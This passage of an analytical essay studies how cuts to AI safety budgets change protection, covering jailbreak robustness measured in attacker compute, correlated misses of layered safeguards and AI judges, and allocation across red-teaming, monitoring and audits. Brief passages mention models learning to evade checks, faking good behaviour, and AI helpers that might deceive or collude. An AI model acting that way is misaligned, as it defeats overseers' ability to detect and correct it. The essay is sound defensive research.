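If a cut in safety training lowers reliability at each step from 0.99 to 0.95, the per-step score falls by 4 per cent, while the 20-step score, the probability of getting all 20 steps right, falls by more than half. In general, since $\ln p^L = L \ln p$, the elasticity of the 20-step score is 20 times that of the per-step score. The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is untrue of real models but found that the calculation matches the reported jumps well.

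They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. For answers of four or five digits, the models seemed to acquire multiplication and addition suddenly when scored on exact answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. The small models had also looked worse than they were because the tests were short. A test with 100 questions cannot measure a success rate of 0.1 per cent, and when the team generated more questions, every model scored above chance.

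Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer's team also created a jump deliberately by changing the score. Networks that compressed and rebuilt images improved steadily when scored by average error, but seemed to gain the skill suddenly when the score counted only images rebuilt to within a fixed error.

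*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on reasoning problems. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, then rose steeply. The last step in one set of problems was a simple division, and few people would expect models to gain that ability suddenly, so the paper suggests that errors accumulating over the steps produced the jump.

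Wei replies that people often want exactly what the all-or-nothing score measures. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This argument is stronger for safety than for arithmetic, because an agent that avoids deleting a company's records at 19 steps out of 20 has still deleted them. Protection is then lost as abruptly as the 20-step score shows, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the model. In other cases the all-or-nothing rule helps the defender. An attacker who must get past the safeguards at all 20 steps, with an 80 per cent chance at each, succeeds about 1 per cent of the time.

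A safety team therefore has reason to report both measures. The 20-step score shows how much harm a cut would do, and the per-step score may give an earlier warning. The team can raise the per-step reliability to the twentieth power and compare the result with the observed 20-step score. If the two agree, the steep fall comes from small per-step errors compounding, and the team may be able to forecast it from results at larger budgets. If the observed score falls much faster, the errors depend on one another or something else has changed in the model. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could forecast the exact-answer scores of larger models, so the team would have to show that such a forecast works.

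Some jumps remain when the measure changes. Wei points to a task of writing words in a phonetic alphabet, where the model's loss, a continuous measure, has a large kink. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where it finds that the predictability Schaeffer and colleagues expected does not hold. It also questions how they decided what counts as a jump. Their score divides the whole range of results by the typical step between neighbouring models, and the survey describes the criterion as a range 100 times the median step. In the invented table, the settings left alone score 8.7 and a perfectly straight line would score 5, so a team using that criterion would miss a loss of 52 points.

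Smooth measures can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. On a four-option question, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25 per cent averages 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to improve on the first, even though neither knows anything about the questions. A safety team relying on such a measure could see steady progress or a gentle decline in a model that had never learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

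Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their two groups resulted from how they scored answers. The groups remained when they replaced exact-answer scoring with the largest loss on any token, which changes continuously. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal activity during single training runs. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

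*From Approximation to Emergence* adds system size as a possible cause. In physics, a transition that is sharp in a large system can look gradual in a small one. If safety training behaves like this, an experiment on small models could show a smooth decline where a large model has a cliff, and no choice of measure would fix that.

### Measuring protection by the attacker's compute

An attack success rate usually comes from a fixed number of attempts, and it becomes uninformative near 0 or 100 per cent. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. After ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100 per cent for both.

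The paper measures protection by the computation an attacker needs, much as security engineers rate a lock or cipher by the work needed to break it. For each number of attempts, it plots the average FLOPs used so far, including those for any helper model, and the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded. The main summary figure is the compute at which that share reaches 50 per cent.

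On an open 8-billion-weight model without safety training, three kinds of attack all succeeded on every request within ten steps, but they reached the halfway mark after 9, 11 and 59 trillion FLOPs. The attack that took the least compute also had similar success rates, 86 and 83 per cent, on two versions of a 4-billion-weight model, one with extra safety training, but it needed 16 per cent more compute to reach the halfway mark on the safety-trained version.

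Against another attack, the original model was more robust when the attacker had little compute, and the safety-trained version was more robust when the attacker had more. A test at a single attack budget could therefore have favoured either version. Against the attack that took the most compute, the original never reached the halfway mark, while the safety-trained version reached it after 189 trillion FLOPs. For the safety-trained version, the compute needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

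The compute an attacker needs is a useful measure for a budget-response curve because it can keep falling after the attack success rate has reached 100 per cent. If halving the safety budget lowers that compute from 60 to 30 trillion FLOPs, the elasticity is 1, even though the success rate after ten attempts has not changed.

Model size can distort the measure, however. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion weights raised the compute for one attack 20-fold, but a model about 15 times larger also takes about 15 times as much compute per query, so most of the increase may not come from stronger resistance. Varying the safety budget on a model of one size avoids this problem. The 50 per cent mark is also a poor choice for the gravest harms, where an attacker who succeeds on 1 per cent of requests may already have what they need. The paper's figures are probably too favourable to the defender, because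 they stop at ten attempts, rely on an automated judge and include no attack adapted to a particular defence.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

A team that tests ten categories of harm across five halvings of the budget makes 50 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the team has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one cliff that is not there. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about BIG-Bench, where at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to search for a jump.

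Preregistration limits this. The team publishes its measure, budgets, number of seeds, candidate curves and definition of a cliff before it sees any outcome. Canale did this for both studies of safety training, posted the analysis code and decision rule, and listed each later departure from the plan, including the two extra sycophancy runs. Readers can therefore compare the registered estimate with the revised one. If the invented team adds seeds only where it dislikes the result, it should also list that as a departure from its plan.

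The plan also has to say how the team will record a target that a run meets between two checks. Suppose the team measures how many safety examples a model needs before attack success falls to 10 per cent, and it checks after 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples. If a run misses the target at 128 and meets it at 256, the number it needed lies somewhere between. Recording 256 could overstate it twofold. Canale instead keeps the interval, with lower end $\ell$ and upper end $u$, and fits the curve by maximising the probability of all the intervals together. Each contributes

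$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \ell-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the fitted logarithm of the amount needed, $\sigma$ the scatter and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The target also has to hold at the next check, so that one lucky reading does not end the count. Canale simulated the design and found that the usual way of drawing a 95 per cent interval covered the true value only 90 to 92 per cent of the time, and a version based on Student's distribution 93 to 96 per cent.

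A run that never meets the target stays in the analysis, recorded as needing more than the largest amount tried. Suppose two of five runs meet the target between 100 and 200 units and three have not met it by 400. Averaging only the two successes suggests that 200 units is enough, although the typical run needs more than 400. Leaving out the failures would hide the kind of collapse the experiment is meant to detect.

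### What one study would cost

In the invented example, running one seed at all six budgets takes 126 units of training compute, about the same as two full-budget runs. Running five seeds with unchanged settings takes 630 units, and the ten extra runs at new budgets take 170. If the team tries four settings once at each budget and then does five final runs at each, the retuned curve takes 1,134 units. The total is about 1,930 units, or about 30 full-budget runs.

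The team also has to test 70 final models, and reducing the training budget does not make the test any smaller. In *Risk Under Pressure*, running all three attacks on one model with one seed took roughly 4 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), using 200 harmful requests and models of up to 8 billion weights. At that rate, testing the 70 models would take 280 to 840 GPU hours. Simpler studies take much less. Canale's main pilot, which used adapters and two-choice questions, took 68 GPU hours for 67 runs.

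Compute is therefore not the main obstacle for small models, but it is at the scale of commercial models. Zhao and colleagues used toy models and partly reset ones because they considered training with many seeds at large scale prohibitively expensive. A company that gives its testers only days would probably not agree to thirty rounds of full safety training.

Other obstacles apply at any size. Researchers who propose a method have little to gain from showing how badly it works on a tenth of the budget. A curve measured for one method, model and attack may also be out of date when the next attack appears. Outsiders often lack what they need to measure the curve themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several of the models in which others had claimed that abilities appeared suddenly, because the companies kept them private. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured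 how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size.

Methods that depend on people are even harder to repeat. A red team that has searched a model for a month cannot search it again for a week as if it knew nothing, so five repetitions at six budgets would take 30 separate teams. A team can instead log when it makes each finding and work out what it had found after a week, as Böhme and Falk did with their fuzzing records. But testers who know they have only a week may search differently from testers in the first week of a longer search.

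## If every method is cut at once, how should the remaining budget be divided?

A developer that loses a third of its safety budget must decide how much to spend on adversarial training, preference data, red-teaming and audits. Cutting each by a third can be the worst choice. The best division depends on how each method's effectiveness falls as its budget shrinks, and on whether the methods tend to miss the same failures.

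### When every curve flattens smoothly

Suppose two methods guard against different harms, and each additional unit of budget spent on either prevents slightly less harm than the one before. If the last unit spent on one method prevents more harm than the last unit spent on the other, moving budget to the first method would reduce total harm. The planner can keep moving budget until the last unit spent on each method prevents the same amount of harm.

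A planner can reach the same division by giving each new unit of budget to whichever method gains most from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that this is optimal for curves of the form $1-(1-p)^m$, and traces the general result to work from 1966. The red-teaming curves have this form, with $m$ as the number of queries. One more query adds $p(1-p)^m$, which never grows as $m$ rises, and the proof relies only on this property.

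Dividing a budget so that the last unit spent on each harm prevents the same amount of damage can produce unequal shares. In an invented case, one harm would do damage of 100 and another damage of 20, and each unit spent on either removes 26 per cent of that harm's remaining damage. With 10 units, the best split is about 7.7 to 2.3, which leaves total damage of 20, while an even split leaves 27. With 5 units, all of them should go to the larger harm, because the fifth unit still prevents more damage there than the first would on the smaller harm.

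When a failure has to get past two methods that guard against the same harm, their miss rates multiply if their misses are independent. Suppose one method misses $e^{-0.3b}$ of failures after $b$ units of budget and the other misses $e^{-0.2b}$. Both have diminishing returns, but the best plan is still to put the whole budget into the first. With 10 units, that lets through 5 per cent of failures, compared with 8 per cent for an even split. Splitting the budget is better only if the first method levels off, as training on random text did in the spam classifiers, or if the second has some other advantage.

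### When one method has a threshold

Suppose method A misses a share $e^{-0.3b}$ of failures when given $b$ units of budget. Method B misses every failure with fewer than 6 units and 10 per cent of failures with 6 or more. Both guard against the same failures, and their misses are independent. The table shows the share of failures that both methods miss.

| Total budget | All on A | 6 on B, the rest on A | 60% on B, 40% on A |
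|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 34% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 5.5% | 38% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 22% | not possible | 55% |

With 5 units, B cannot work, so the best plan is to spend everything on A, which lets 22 per cent of failures through. With 6 units, it is better to spend everything on B, which lets 10 per cent through. With 10 units, spending 6 on B and 4 on A lets 3 per cent through, compared with 5 per cent if all 10 go to A. A planner who gave each unit to the method with the largest immediate gain would never find this split, because the first five units spent on B have no effect.

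The last column shows an across-the-board cut. A team that starts with the best plan for 10 units and cuts both methods by a tenth lets through 34 per cent of failures instead of 3. If it makes the whole cut to A, it lets through 4.1 per cent.

B is worth funding here because 6 units spent on B let through 10 per cent of whatever reaches it, while the same 6 units spent on A would let through 17 per cent. This comparison is the same for any total budget of 6 units or more. If B's threshold were above 7.7 units, A would let less through for the same money, and the team should not fund B at any budget.

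S-shaped curves fall between the two cases. Suppose a developer uses the S-shaped method from the first section against two different harms, and each use gives 80 points of protection for 100 units. With 50 units in all, an even split gives 26 points on each harm, or 52 together, while spending everything on one gives 71. With 80 units, the even split wins by 122 points to 79. At the smaller budget, total protection is therefore higher if one harm gets no funding, which the developer may find unacceptable if that harm is catastrophic.

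Running a sound adversarial training recipe for fewer rounds looks like A. A certification test that needs several thousand clean prompts looks more like B, as does a biology test that needs one particular virologist.

### When the methods miss the same failures

The 3 per cent depends on A catching failures that B misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ when both see the same input:

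$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With 10 units split 4 to 6, $p_1$ is 0.30 and $p_2$ is 0.10, so the joint miss rate is $0.030 + 0.138\rho$. The split beats spending all 10 units on A only if $\rho$ is below about 0.14. In the worst case, when A also misses everything that B misses, the split lets through 10 per cent of failures, twice as many as A would with all 10 units.

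Measured correlations fall on both sides of that line. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent. Their correlation was about 0.43, at which the split in the example would leave 9 per cent. One of those judges paired with fixed text-matching rules missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the independent prediction, although the rules alone missed more than the second judge did. Nobody was trying to defeat the checks in this test, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that avoid matching them.

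Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards around an open chatbot and compared which harmful requests got past each one. For every pair of safeguards, they could not distinguish the overlap from that between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get through than others. In every comparison precise enough to tell, multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates made the whole stack look safer than it was.

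The evidence on methods that shape a model's goals is only reasoned judgment. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) first consider ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, or a task on which judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

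Training on human preferences, training on AI preferences and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one share five of the seven weaknesses that Dung and Mai list. They also cost the least to add to current practice. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are a proposed AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and a scheme in which people break hard tasks into pieces for AI helpers. Both would cost far more, and a low willingness or ability to pay for safety is itself one of the seven weaknesses. A shrinking budget therefore pushes a developer towards the techniques most likely to fail together.

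Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent in places. They write that the AI helpers in the task-splitting scheme might deceive people or collude, but they mark the scheme as safe from both in their table. The case for spending on a dissimilar method is stronger than any single entry in the table.

### Half a dozen imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies the same idea to a whole development process. The essay proposes about half a dozen "largely-independent lines of defense" against misalignment, including interpretability audits, red-teaming and monitoring after release. When a check finds a warning sign, developers look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning and try again. The checks don't have to be reliable individually, but each has to be a substantial, production-quality effort.

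Suppose a developer runs six checks that fail independently, and each misses 30 per cent of misaligned models when fully funded. Together they miss 0.07 per cent. If the budget is halved, the developer can keep three checks at full funding, which together miss 2.7 per cent, or run all six at half funding. If a half-funded check misses 40 per cent, six of them together miss 0.4 per cent and are the better choice. If a half-funded check misses 80 per cent, six of them miss 26 per cent, and the developer should keep three fully funded checks.

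Repeated attempts add to the damage. The essay warns that training until a model passes favours models that can evade the checks. It suggests that this cycle might run thousands of times without much harm if every check is excellent, but that a handful of cycles could lead to failure if there are only two or three checks. Even if models don't learn to evade the checks, when ten attempts each produce a misaligned model, the chance that at least one passes is 0.7 per cent with six full checks and 24 per cent with three.

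These figures assume the checks are independent, which the essay does not claim to have shown. It proposes that researchers build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any get past all the checks at once. That work also takes money, and a developer under pressure may drop it early because cutting it doesn't visibly stop any check from running.

### One shortage, several weak layers

A shortage can make two methods fail together even if they work in completely different ways, because the same short deadline weakens both. Suppose each method misses 10 per cent of failures in a normal release and 50 per cent in a rushed one, and half of all releases are rushed. Each method misses 30 per cent on average, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 9 per cent of failures get past both. The true figure is 13 per cent, the average of 1 per cent in normal releases and 25 per cent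 in rushed ones.

The true figure also describes either kind of release poorly. A developer could reduce the damage by reserving resources for one method, such as its own compute and a fixed number of staff days, so that shortages elsewhere don't affect it. In the example, if one method always misses 10 per cent, the average share that gets through falls from 13 per cent to 3.

### When one method's value depends on another

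Methods can also depend on each other more directly, when one works properly only after the other has worked. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, found such a case with inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Earlier work on OpenAI's reasoning models had found that longer reasoning made many text attacks fail but helped less against stronger attacks and attacks on images.

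McDonald and colleagues used three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with no, light or heavy adversarial training. They asked each version about an object's shape, colour or texture while an attacker with full access to the model altered the image step by step to force a wrong answer. To add inference compute, they put a correct description in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times.

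| Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no description | With five repetitions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 times |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 times |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5 times |

When the attacker could change the image only a quarter as much, the lightly trained model also improved, from 19 steps to 27, though with wide margins of error. The amount of adversarial training a model needs before extra inference compute helps therefore seems to depend on how strong the attack is.

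A second experiment used 200 attacked images and let the models reason before classifying each one. Accuracy rose from 38.0 to 44.5 per cent without adversarial training and from 62.0 to 73.0 per cent with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues report only the gains of the adversarially trained models as statistically significant. The difference between gains of 6.5 and 11 points on 200 images is weak evidence on its own, so the conclusion depends mostly on the attack-step experiment. Most of the models were small, and all of them handled images.

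If the pattern holds more widely, a developer that cuts adversarial training and hopes longer reasoning will compensate loses the protection from that training and also makes the reasoning less effective. The developer then cannot value each method separately. It has to measure the gain from another unit of inference compute on a model with the amount of adversarial training it will fund.

### Short of money or unwilling to spend it

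So far the planner has wanted the most protection the money can buy. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines when that is true. It describes a developer who gives up some usefulness, such as speed of progress, in exchange for safety. Anyone who wants more safety can look for techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more.

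The post distinguishes two reasons why the budget might be small. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but faces a constraint, such as a competitor a year behind that it thinks would be dangerous if it took the lead. Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risk and spends on safety only because someone has influence over the developer.

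The allocation rules fit the rushed developer directly. They can also fit the unwilling developer if the people applying the pressure choose the measures. For example, employees who threaten to leave might win concessions up to some total cost and choose the most protective measures within it. But if the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer will tend to pick measures that satisfy those groups, and Redwood argues that "safety budget" is then no longer a useful idea.

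In the example with methods A and B, suppose an outside assessor checks only whether the developer uses both methods. Spending 5 units on each would pass but let through 22 per cent of failures, while the same 10 units, split differently, could let through only 3 per cent. Asking for a bigger total might not help, because the developer could spend the extra on whatever else looks good. An advocate would do better to ask for a specific minimum that outsiders can check, such as 6 units on B.

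The post is based on its author's experience and has no data on how often each situation occurs. Its author expects both to arise, and a single company could face both at once if it is short of time on one product and unwilling to delay another.

### Planning without knowing the threshold

The example assumes the planner knows the threshold is 6, but few developers have a measured curve, and results at one budget are weak evidence about distant ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves a related point about the top of the curve. It constructs two sets of tasks with the same 10 per cent success rate per attempt and the same correlation between attempts. Repeated attempts eventually solve every task in one set but only 53 per cent in the other.

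In this example, a planner should choose B only if $q$, the probability that B works at 6 units, is above 93 per cent. Spending the 6 units on B lets through an average share $1-0.9q$ of whatever reaches it, while spending them on A lets through 0.165. A planner who is 80 per cent sure that B works should put everything on A, even though B is probably the better method.

Funding a method somewhat above its estimated threshold can be worthwhile. Suppose the planner has 10 units, is 95 per cent sure that B works at 6 and certain that it works at 7. Spending 6 on B leaves 4.4 per cent of failures on average, and spending 7 leaves 4.1 per cent.

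Running a trial may be a better use of the budget than adding a margin. If the planner is only 70 per cent sure that 6 units are enough, and a trial using half a unit would settle the question, running it and then choosing the better plan leaves an average of 4.2 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for spending everything on A. This assumes a perfect trial. A trial on a small model would be less informative, since the threshold may rise with model size.

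Past work can also put an upper limit on the threshold. If a team has already seen B work at 6 units on the same model, the threshold is no higher than 6, so the team should cut A's budget first and leave B's unchanged.

If a further cut is possible, the order of spending matters too. A team that expects 10 units, spends 5 on B and then loses the rest has no protection. If it spends 4 on A first and learns of the cut before starting B, it can spend the fifth unit on A and let through 22 per cent of failures, the same as if it had planned for 5 units from the start. Some threshold methods take weeks to prepare, so the team cannot leave them until last and needs a firm commitment of the full amount before it starts.
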